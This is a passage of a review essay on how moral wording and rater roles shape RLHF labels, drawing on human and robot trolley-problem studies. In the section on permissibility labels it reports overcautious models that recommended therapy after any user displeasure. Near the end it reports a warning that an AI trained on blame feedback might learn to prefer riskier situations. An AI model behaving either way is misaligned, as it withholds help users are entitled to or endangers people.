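Few of these people were answering at random. In one controversial case, 20 participants always chose the same patient, 26 did so 70% to 99% of the time, and only nine fell below 70%, where most people answering at random would be. Converse's sharp division doesn't fit this pattern. Most of the inconsistent participants seem to have leaned toward one patient without having a settled view.

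Boerstler and colleagues found that answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority. Such a person may be uncertain, or may be indifferent, which would be a stable attitude but would give them no reason to choose the same patient every time. The labels look the same in either case, and these cases are the most useful for teaching a model where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

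*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the case, and were less consistent in cases with more trade-offs. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. The gap was five points when they trained one model on everyone's answers.

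Some participants gradually relied on fewer of the patients' features. A developer should prefer their earlier answers if they were getting tired, but their later answers if they were working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

These studies give a baseline for research on moral words. The figures from Boerstler and colleagues imply that a person asked the same controversial question twice would give conflicting answers about one time in five. If an experimenter asked each rater a "should" question one week and a "permissible" question the next, and 20% of the answers changed, that could easily have happened without changing the word. The baseline would be much lower for clear cases, and it may differ for raters judging AI outputs, since the participants in these studies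 were choosing between kidney patients.

Random instability in people's answers would mostly cancel out in group averages, so it can't explain why outcomes influenced judgements of blame much more than judgements of wrongness in Cushman's experiments. The constructed-preference view can explain this difference only if the word "blame" reliably makes people think of the outcome. That explanation is close to the view that blame and wrongness are different judgements.

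### A fault to remove or a difference to keep

The two views still lead to different decisions about the data. Suppose 80% of raters say it is permissible for the assistant to refuse the job reference, and 30% say it should refuse. On the distinct-judgements view, both figures are informative, so a developer would keep the labels apart, using the "permissible" labels to decide what to allow and the "should" labels to decide what to encourage.

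On the constructed-preference view, the gap between wordings suggests that the question may be producing the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and offering an "unsure" option. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest excluding or giving less weight to labels that change with the wording. If a developer treated "should" and "permissible" as equivalent, that filter would remove the answers of raters who think refusing is acceptable but second best. But a developer who kept every difference could train two reward models on what is mostly noise.

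In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues regard disagreement between raters as a sign of differing values. They found that safety models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual people, which would not have helped if the ratings were purely random. But some of the improvement could come from habits in using the scale, such as giving high scores to everything, rather than from differing values.

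An experiment could test whether the wording has a real effect or the differences are noise by asking each rater both questions twice, some weeks apart. If a rater's two "should" answers match each other much better than they match the "permissible" answers, the word has a stable effect. If they match each other no better, the choice of word adds little. A stable effect would rule out the possibility that raters are answering at random, but the question could still be creating the answer, because a word can bring the same considerations to mind every time.

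The experimenter could then show raters their own conflicting answers and ask whether they stand by both. Someone who thinks the assistant is allowed to refuse but should do better has no reason to change either answer. The rater who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0 would probably want to change one of those scores.

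## The view that the question should match the rater's job

A rater may have a settled opinion about the job reference but not know whether the developer wants it. Suppose the rater thinks the assistant should refuse (C) but knows that the company prefers an accurate letter (B). The word "should" doesn't make clear whose judgement to record. On the role view, no wording is neutral about this, so a developer has to decide what the labels are for before choosing the words. The role view is mainly about what a developer ought to do, and someone could combine it with any of the other three views, which try to explain why answers differ.

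D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, support the claim about neutrality by comparing RLHF to two older practices, survey research and content moderation. RLHF collects people's judgements, as surveys do, and also determines what a system may produce, as moderation does. They argue that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements, so the labels reflect a narrow moral position.

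### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can freely overrule them.

In the evidence role, raters tell designers something the designers can't settle by making a decision. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's belief, such as whether a word is offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.

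In the authority role, raters act as representatives of the public, and their decision counts because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater doesn't have this authority. The group has to be random or representative, and the designers probably have to agree to be bound by its decision.

Each role calls for different questions and different ways of handling the answers:

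| Role | Sample question | Whom to choose | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with relevant knowledge | Compare raters with each other | Usually one verdict |
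| Evidence about community views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both comparisons, since real disagreement is expected | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random or representative group | Avoid both comparisons | By a fair rule, perhaps a majority vote |

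Majority voting makes sense for facts because errors can cancel out. If three raters each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But if 80 of 100 raters prefer the accurate letter (B) to the letter as asked (A), the meaning of the other 20 answers depends on the raters' job. They are mistakes if the raters were applying company policy, but if the developer wanted to know what the community thinks, they are part of the finding, and a single verdict for (B) would discard them.

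Coyne notes that an instruction like "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" could be given to raters in any role. The same is true of questions that use "should", "permissible" or "blame" on their own. "Is it permissible for the assistant to refuse?" could be reworded for raters with three different jobs, with little change to the moral word: "Does company policy permit it to refuse?", "Would most people think it may refuse?" or "Should we allow it to refuse?"

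Some roles conflict. For example, a developer can't give raters authority and also remove those who disagree with the designers. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves prefer to follow an outside standard, such as the community's view of harm. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how courts select them.

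### Three projects from 2022

Coyne applies these roles to three early RLHF projects. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", which plainly describes the extension role. They also tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

Coyne thinks the workers in the Anthropic project served mainly as a source of evidence. Bai and colleagues chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, didn't filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The workers agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time, which would have been a serious failure if their job was to extend the researchers' judgement, but not necessarily if it was to provide independent evidence. The figure doesn't show which side was right.

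Raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, judged whether replies broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne classes these judgments as evidence about an objective matter. That seems only half right. A rater can report as a fact that a reply gives financial advice, but the designers decided that the assistant should avoid giving it.

Coyne describes three ways a project can go wrong. The first is self-defeat, when its parts work against each other. For example, Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which diluted the independent judgement they seemed to want. Coyne also criticises OpenAI for asking prospective InstructGPT raters how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, since this treats them as independent experts. But the designers may have wanted raters who would notice such speech,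 which would fit Coyne's exception for designers who prefer to follow an outside standard.

Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to choose their own roles. InstructGPT raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without knowing whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree.

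Misattribution means describing the raters' role inaccurately in public. A company might say that representatives of the public set its assistant's limits, even though it selected raters who agreed with its staff. If the assistant then caused harm, the company would appear less responsible than it was.

### Whether raters accept the role

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested whether a question can assign raters a role. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys raters' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks raters to apply a single belief given in guidelines. Descriptive annotation corresponds roughly to Coyne's evidence about community views, and prescriptive annotation to extension.

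They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
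| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about "criteria" didn't make raters agree more. Without detailed guidelines, they apparently fell back on their own views, and the two groups without them tended to be divided over the same posts. A developer who writes "according to company policy" on the form but doesn't explain the policy will therefore probably get personal opinions. However, agreement measures only how far raters differ, so two groups could be equally divided even if one question led more people to call the posts hateful.

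Raters also bring moral views to tasks that seem to be about sorting content. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images and analysed the 5,372 comments they left. A language model detected moral sentiment in 24.4% of the comments but none in the instructions. The percentage is rough because the model missed more than half of the moral sentiments human coders had found when it was tested on other text.

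Wang and colleagues describe the task as emphasising neutrality, but raters were instructed to refer to their "unique values" and personal experiences, so those who brought in morals were following instructions. The study is better evidence that raters make moral judgements when asked about harm than that they resist a neutral role.

Another of its results creates a problem for the evidence role. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it, and 79% gave higher average scores for other people. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. Coyne allows a developer to learn a community's views either by sampling its members or by asking people to predict them. If this diverse group was at all typical, the two methods would have given different answers. The wording may explain part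 of the gap. The form asked how harmful "any other people" would find the image, which a rater could take to mean the most sensitive person who might see it.

Telling raters what the labels are for seems an obvious remedy, but it can also change their answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which over two-thirds of crowdworkers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them when it was confusing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people decided whether to accept proposed splits of a sum of money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and involved $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed them to teach it the behaviour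 they wanted.

It is appropriate for raters in the authority role to consider the effects of their ratings, just as legislators should consider the effects of their votes. This is a problem when ratings are used as evidence, because a rater who calls a reply "offensive" to get it blocked is no longer reporting whether it offends people.

### Changing the question to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) changed a question to make people's answers fit the assumptions about people built into an algorithm. Participants first learned the scoring rules, then compared short routes for a delivery van on a grid. The van lost one point for each ordinary square it crossed and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

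The algorithm predicts choices with the same logistic formula that reward models use, but it needs an assumption about what people compare. One possibility is partial return, the points the van earns on the route shown. Another is regret, the points it loses by not driving as well as possible:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the highest score still available from a position. Suppose V starts at 40. Route 1 takes three moves away from the destination and ends on a coin, so it earns −2 and leaves V at 37. Its regret is 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5. Route 2 takes three moves towards the destination, so it earns −3 and leaves V at 43. Its regret is 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. Someone who compares partial return will choose route 1, and someone who compares regret will choose route 2.

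The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, and each person compared 50 pairs. These 27 people remained after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 recruits for inattention or poor understanding of the task.

With the plain question, partial return correctly predicted 54.8% of choices and regret predicted 69.9%. Asking about "immediate outcomes" raised partial return's accuracy to 65.2%. Asking about "decision-making" did not significantly change regret's accuracy, which was 68.7%. People may already have been thinking about the quality of the driving when they read "prefer", which would have left little room for improvement.

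The 10-point effect is less certain than its p-value of 0.016 suggests. The test treated 871 answers as independent, but they came from only 18 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers also excluded people after assigning them to groups, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the question they were asked.

A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers intended the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and the van's prospects at the end of the route. It didn't significantly move answers towards that rule, and instead moved them towards regret.

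### Better measurement or steering

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their new questions don't change what people value, only how people turn their values into answers. This is reasonable in their experiment, because everyone had learned the same point values and the researchers could check the results against them. In the original task, algorithms trained on answers to either new question more often learned to drive nearly perfectly than algorithms trained on answers to the "prefer" question. Moral ratings have no agreed scoring system, so a developer can't check this way whether a new question measures people's values better or distorts them.

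Another experiment in the same paper looks more like steering people toward answers that many of them only half believed. The researchers trained ten people to choose the route with the higher partial return, and the rule then predicted 75.5% of their choices, compared with 53.7% for an untrained group. But when asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they averaged 4.2. People trained to use regret averaged 6.3.

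Whether that is a fault depends on the rater's job. Raters who extend the designers' judgement don't need to agree with the rule they apply. But the same labels are misleading if the developer presents them as evidence of what people value. Changing only the question is less intrusive. Labels from "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" are accurate as long as the developer stores them as judgements of immediate outcomes. The steering begins when the developer treats them as answers to "Which path do you prefer?"

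### Which moral question suits which job

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality a developer wants in a model, and giving raters the role that suits each one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) partly follows this approach. Its guidelines require raters judging helpfulness to ignore safety concerns and "moral responsibility". A dangerous reply can therefore score highly if it solves the user's problem, so these labels are useful only alongside separate safety labels.

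Judging by how the words work, the three moral questions can be divided similarly. "Should" suits choosing among actions. Raters need to see the realistic alternatives and to know whether to judge by honesty, the user's interests or company policy. Their answers compare replies, and the usual kind of reward model learns from such comparisons.

"Is it permissible?" works better for setting limits, with raters answering separately for each reply. The developer should keep these yes/no labels instead of turning them into rankings, which don't record where the limit lies. Training on limits can also go too far. Bai and colleagues found that some of their models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by adding prompts that asked for help.

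The question "How much blame does it deserve?" suits a review after something has gone wrong. Reviewers should know what happened, what the assistant knew, and what the user and the developer did, so that they can divide the blame among all three. Blame scores are risky as training labels because outcomes affect them. If the assistant writes the same misleading letter to two employers and only one loses money, the letters could get different scores, and a model can't learn better conduct from that difference.

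A developer still has to choose a role for each question. For Coyne, this depends mainly on what kind of standard would make an answer correct:

- If the answer is correct whatever anyone believes, raters should provide evidence about facts.
- Where a community's values settle the matter, they should provide evidence about those values.
- If reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, extension or authority may be appropriate.

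Coyne would leave an assistant's tone to its designers, but would ask representatives of the public whether the assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a company's product should discuss it is a political question.

Moral questions are hard to place on this list. Someone who believes in moral facts will want raters with good judgement to decide whether the misleading letter is permissible, while someone who thinks morality depends on a community's values will want a representative sample. Coyne acknowledges that this choice is "effectively a metaethical question", one about the nature of morality. A developer has to choose a role for raters before philosophers agree on the answer, so the choice will be contestable.

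### Picking the question to get the answer

If 80% of raters say the assistant may refuse to write the job reference and 30% say it should, a developer who wants it to refuse can ask whether refusing is permissible and truthfully report that 80% said yes. A developer who wants it to help can ask whether it should refuse and, just as truthfully, report that only 30% said yes. Matching the question to the rater's job limits this freedom but doesn't remove it, because the developer also chooses the job.

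It may be hard to word a question so that it produces a particular answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote three questions to shift people's answers, and only the one about "immediate outcomes" had a significant effect in the intended direction. But their samples were small, and a company could try twenty wordings and keep the one that gave the most convenient answers. A developer could guard against this by fixing the job, the role and the wording before collecting any labels, giving some raters an alternative question, and publishing both sets of results.

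Outsiders would need those details to check the choice. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is not enough for this kind of scrutiny.

The objection is most serious for the authority role, because raters have little real authority if the company controls what they vote on. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that can overrule them, and that a developer could likewise set up the process and then stay out of it. But the law often protects such agencies from interference, whereas a developer can usually reword the form or discard the labels without telling the raters.

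## Whether wording matters when the agent judged is an AI

Most evidence on moral words comes from people judging other people, such as drunk drivers, welders and careless parents, but raters who label training data usually judge an AI. Wording might have the same effect in both cases. It might also have a smaller effect for AI, if people hold machines to simpler standards, or a larger one, if people are unsure whether a word like "blame" applies to a machine. Psychologists have studied this mainly by putting a robot into a version of the trolley problem.

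### The repairman and the repair robot

The 2015 study by Malle and colleagues that compared "permissible" with "wrong" also included a robot. The researchers ran two online experiments with 316 people, using a story that many later studies have reused. In the story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is about to crash into a wall. An agent inspecting the rail switch can divert the train onto a side rail, saving the four but killing a miner working there. The agent was a repairman for some participants and an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" for others. Only the participants who judged wrongness learned what the agent decided before they answered.

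| Judgement | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the train is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| Diverting the train was wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Not diverting the train was wrong | 15% | 30% |

The two words give quite different impressions of how people judge robots. The gap between the agents was 13 points for "permissible" and 36 points for "wrong". Replacing "not permissible" with "wrong" raised condemnation of the repairman for diverting the train but lowered condemnation of the robot from 22% to 13%. If raters had applied the same cutoff for each word to both agents, the change in wording would have moved condemnation in the same direction for both.

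The samples are too small to support many conclusions, however. The wrongness percentages probably come from groups of about 40, because that experiment had to divide its participants by both agent and decision. At that size, the 36-point gap between the agents is unlikely to be due to chance, but either of the changes between wordings could be. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the permissibility answers of 127 of the original participants and found 65.4% for the repairman and 73.5% for the robot. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = .36).

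The wrongness gap didn't replicate either. Malle and Scheutz reported three further studies of the same kind of dilemma in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*. According to Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants thought the decision equally wrong whether a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a computer in a box made it. The best early evidence that "wrong" and "permissible" work differently for robots has therefore not held up.

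### "Should" and "permissible" for the same agent

*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,002 American adults about the mine-train story. Each participant judged one agent, answering yes or no to whether it was morally permissible for the agent to divert the train and whether the agent should do it. Two versions of the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In one, participants still judged the robot. In the other, they judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, and whether the engineers should do so.

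| Agent judged | Permissible | Should | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% | 2.0 points |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% | 7.6 points |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% | 6.5 points |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% | 2.4 points |

Participants were as permissive of the robot as of the repairman, as long as the story didn't mention the engineers. Slightly more people said the robot should divert the train, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .143). Chen and Xie note that Malle and colleagues (2025) also found, across thirteen studies, much the same norms for humans and robots in dilemmas like this one.

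For every agent, more people said it should divert the train than said it was permissible to do so (71.4% versus 66.8% overall). This agrees with the result that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal attributed to Gold and colleagues, but Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal themselves found that "should" drew harsher answers. The direction of the effect may depend on the dilemma, since they used five different ones.

The gap between answers to the "permissible" and "should" questions was about seven points when people judged a robot and about two when they judged humans. Chen and Xie describe the mismatch between the two answers as stable across all four versions. They hadn't predicted the difference between robots and humans, and a rough calculation from their totals puts it at the edge of statistical significance. The effect of the wording clearly doesn't vanish for AI agents and may be somewhat larger, but in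 this story it never changed which answer had a majority.

### Obligatory but not allowed

Because everyone answered both questions, Chen and Xie could also count how many individuals gave different answers:

| | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should divert the train | 626 | 89 |
| The agent should not divert the train | 43 | 244 |

The 43 people in the bottom left are easy to understand. They thought diverting the train was permissible but that the agent should not do it. About twice as many people, the 89 in the top right, thought the agent should divert the train even though it was not permissible, which breaks the principle that "should" implies "permissible".

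Some of these answers were probably slips. The share of participants who gave two different answers, 13%, is close to the rate at which people in the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues departed from their usual choice in controversial cases. But slips alone should produce about equal numbers of mismatches in each direction, and the split of 89 to 43 is far too uneven to be explained that way. If slips account for 43 people in each direction, the remaining 46 or so, just under 5% of the sample, really thought the agent should do something impermissible.

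A defender of the single-judgement view can say that those people needed less approval of the act to say "should" than to say "permissible". This explanation fits both the direction of the mismatch and an exploratory analysis in which Chen and Xie looked for values that predicted people's answers. People who cared more about proportion between means and results were more likely to say yes to both questions, and people who cared more about purity were less likely to. Each link had nearly the same strength for both words. If people made a separate judgement for each word, the predictors would probably differ more.

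Chen and Xie prefer an explanation closer to the distinct-judgements view. In a tragic dilemma, the duty to save four lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it, so the agent must divert the train but still violates the ban by doing so. They suggest that a fast mental process condemns the killing while a slower one weighs the outcomes, and that each question measures a different process. A simpler possibility is that some participants applied a different standard to each question. The "permissible" question was about moral permission, while the "should" question left the standard open, so they may have judged the first by a rule against killing (or by the law) and the second by what would turn out best. Comparing the written reasons of the 89 with those of the other participants could help to decide between these explanations.

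A developer who inferred a "permissible" label from a "should" label would have been wrong for 12% of the people in this sample who said "should", although the inference seems safe in theory. The error may well be rarer for ordinary requests, where the assistant usually has at least one acceptable option.

### When the story mentions the engineers

Adding to the story that engineers had programmed the robot changed the answers more than the choice of moral word did. The share who thought diverting permissible fell by 9.2 points (p = .029), and the share who thought the robot should do it fell by 10.4 points (p = .008). The questions about the robot stayed the same, so this is an effect of item wording. When the questions were about the engineers, approval was lower than for the robot described without mention of engineers, by 8.1 points on "permissible" (p = .053) and 13.4 points on "should"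 (p = .001).

Chen and Xie call this a programmer visibility effect and describe the shift as substantial, which slightly overstates it. They made ten such comparisons, five for each word, and only the largest difference would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The conclusion also depends on the word and the comparison. Compared with the repairman, the programmed robot did significantly worse on "permissible" (p = .027) but not on "should" (p = .233). A majority favoured diverting the train in every version.

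The effect has two plausible explanations. Programming turns a desperate choice into a rule for every future case, and people may dislike the rule more than the single act. Or they may object to machines making such decisions at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found that objection across nine studies of driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind.

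The reasons participants wrote down suggest that the standing rule is the cause, at least for the engineers. Chen and Xie had a language model sort all 1,002 explanations by theme. The complaint that robots shouldn't make life-or-death decisions appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed one, a difference that might account for half of the fall in approval. But it appeared in only 5.6% of explanations about the engineers, who had the lowest "should" figure. A general aversion to machine decisions also doesn't explain why the plain robot did no worse than the repairman. Unfamiliarity with AI is probably not the cause either, because people's knowledge, use and training made no detectable difference. Chen and Xie had not planned these analyses in advance and treat them as tentative.

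Another of their exploratory findings may reflect the wording of the items more than participants' moral views. Participants rated how much "purity" matters when judging human behaviour and when judging AI, and scored it 1.3 to 1.9 points higher for AI on a five-point scale. But the statement about humans concerned sacred standards, religious sanctity and social decency, while the one about AI said that nobody should use such systems to violate human dignity. Many people care about dignity but not sanctity, which could explain the higher scores for AI.

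For the job reference, the equivalent change would be from "Should the assistant refuse?" to "Should the company train the assistant to refuse?" The second question is arguably more accurate, because the label will influence the assistant's behaviour in many later conversations. If the mine-train result carries over, the second wording would make raters more cautious about endorsing a sacrifice, but the result doesn't show whether they would also be more cautious about endorsing an ordinary refusal.

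### Blame for doing nothing

Judgments of human and robot agents differ more consistently when the question is about blame. In a 2015 study, participants blamed a human repairman more for diverting a train than for doing nothing, although most thought diverting it was permissible. They blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting the train.

Komatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 503 people in Japan. They then ran a second version in Japan and the US, in which the agent could stop the train by opening a chute that would drop a worker to his death. Participants first judged permissibility, then learned what the agent had decided and marked on a slider how much blame the agent deserved, from none to the most possible.

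| Question | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch (Japan)** | | |
| Diverting is permissible | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Blame for diverting | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Blame for not diverting | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| **Chute (Japan and US)** | | |
| Opening the chute is permissible | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| Blame for opening it | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Blame for not opening it | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the human and the robot about equally for acting, but blamed the robot eight or nine points more for doing nothing. Americans were about as permissive of the robot opening the chute (54.8%) as of the human (56.8%). Their blame gap was smaller and not significant on its own, but Komatsu and colleagues report that a series of American studies with over 3,000 people had found such a gap on average. They think people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to kill someone, and so make allowances for the human that they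 don't make for a robot.

A developer who asked only about permissibility would therefore conclude that Americans hold humans and AI systems to the same standard, while one who asked about blame would find a double standard. This fits the distinct-judgements view better than the single-judgement view, since in Malle's account blame depends on extra information, such as the agent's reasons, that a judgement of permissibility doesn't need.

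A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so the difference in blame between agents matters less for training than the difference between each agent's two options. Blame separated the robot's options less clearly than the human's, which could affect training. In the switch story, the human got 16 points more blame for acting than for doing nothing, while the robot got only 6 more, which could be due to chance. In the chute story, the gaps were 27 points for the human and 19 for the robot. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises a similar result from a study of a drone strike. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but gave artificial agents similar blame for either choice. When the agent is an AI, blame may therefore be a weaker guide to which action people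 prefer.

The same figures suggest that one effect of wording is smaller when the agent is an AI. Most of Chen and Xie's participants said the repairman should divert the train, yet people in Japan blamed him much more for doing so than for doing nothing. "Should" and "blame" labels would therefore rank his two options in opposite orders. The two words conflicted much less for the robot. This comparison combines different samples from different countries, so it needs a direct test.

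Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, come closest to testing whether wording matters, because they asked the same people several questions. In their first experiment, 195 Chinese students read about a railway worker or an AI program in the classic trolley dilemma and rated the agent's behaviour on 100-point scales. Blame averaged 44 for the AI and 32 for the human. Participants also rated the AI's behaviour as less moral, but not as significantly less permissible or more wrong. The AI got more blame whether it acted or not, unlike in the studies by Malle's group.

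Two problems weaken this as evidence for treating "blame" as a separate question. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the gap for blame was larger than the gap for wrongness, which went in the same direction (about 49 compared with 44). The result also changed when another 236 students judged both the trolley case and the footbridge case, in which the agent pushes someone off a bridge. In the trolley case, they rated the AI's action significantly less permissible than the human's (50 compared with 59), while the difference in blame shrank to about four points. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern consistent with the earlier one, but the effect had moved from blame to permissibility. In the footbridge case, the students judged humans and AI alike on every question.

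### Whether the blame is meant for the machine

A blame score for an AI is hard to interpret if raters are thinking of the people who built it. Komatsu and colleagues searched participants' explanations for comments that a robot lacks moral capacities or that its designers are to blame. In the chute study, fewer than 5% of people in the robot condition made such a comment when explaining their answer about permissibility. When explaining their blame score, 18% did, and almost 24% of Americans did. The word "blame" thus led some people who had just accepted a question about permissibility to reject the question about blame. This is perhaps the clearest wording effect specific to AI agents.

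Komatsu and colleagues dropped those people before comparing average scores. This is reasonable for studying how people blame robots when they are willing to, but it removed about 21% of the robot group and nobody from the human group. If all of them had stayed in and given the robot no blame, its average blame for not opening the chute would have been about 19 instead of 23.7, still above the human's 14.3. Its average for opening the chute would have been about 33, well below the human's 41.2. That assumption is extreme, but part of the double standard does depend on whose answers the researchers count, so a developer who keeps every rater could get a different result from the published one.

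When people have someone else to hold responsible, they often shift responsibility to that person. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, described a war crime to 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany. A pilot, either a human or an AI system that makes its own decisions, bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both cases. They held the AI much less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both cases. Still, the AI's average responsibility score was above the midpoint of the scale, even though participants had already answered a separate question about who *caused* the deaths.

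Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found a similar trade-off across three studies with 628 people, in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. But here people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The chain of command could explain the contrast with the war-crime study, since a general has authority over an AI they dispatch, while a driver has none over a machine in the next lane. In this respect, an assistant's developer and user are both more like the general than the driver.

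Stuart and Kneer tested more directly whether people mean what they say about machines. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Participants found the act equally wrong in all three cases but blamed the robot somewhat less. The company got about as much blame as the employee, so the robot can't have been blamed less only because it isn't a person. Participants then rated four descriptions. One said that Jarvis "knew" about the pollution, with the verb in scare quotes, and another said only that Jarvis "had information" about it. Participants didn't favour the more cautious descriptions for the robot, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

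That conclusion is less secure because half of the versions stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so people who agreed may have been repeating what they had read. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* suggests that this kind of mental language affects people's judgments. People initially rated a human's responsibility higher when an action had bad consequences. After the researchers removed the mental language from the stories and clarified the responsibility question, people instead gave both humans and robots more praise and saw more intention when the consequences were good. Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell which one mattered.

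Worse outcomes tend to increase blame for human agents, but Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot *less* when the pollution made people ill than when rain diluted it. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a human who can be held responsible. They also warn that an AI trained on such feedback could learn to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people. The evidence is thin, since the drop in blame was only just significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't. The finding also conflicts with *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), which describes over 80 experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This conflict is a problem for training on blame, because it leaves unclear whether causing harm raises or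 lowers the blame an AI receives.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies, few of which directly measured whether people see machines as moral agents, so it also relies on indirect signs such as blame. If some of that blame is meant for the makers, it overstates how far people see the machine itself as an agent. A rating form could reduce this ambiguity by asking separately about the assistant, the user and the developer, and by letting raters say that blame doesn't apply.

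### From mine trains to chat assistants

An assistant asked for a job reference is in a very different situation from a robot at a rail switch. It usually has more than two options, nobody is about to die, and it is responding to a user's request. Most people also favour diverting the train, which leaves little room for differences between agents to appear. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff that makes this point and finds a difference when resources are scarce, where more people say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than say so of a human.

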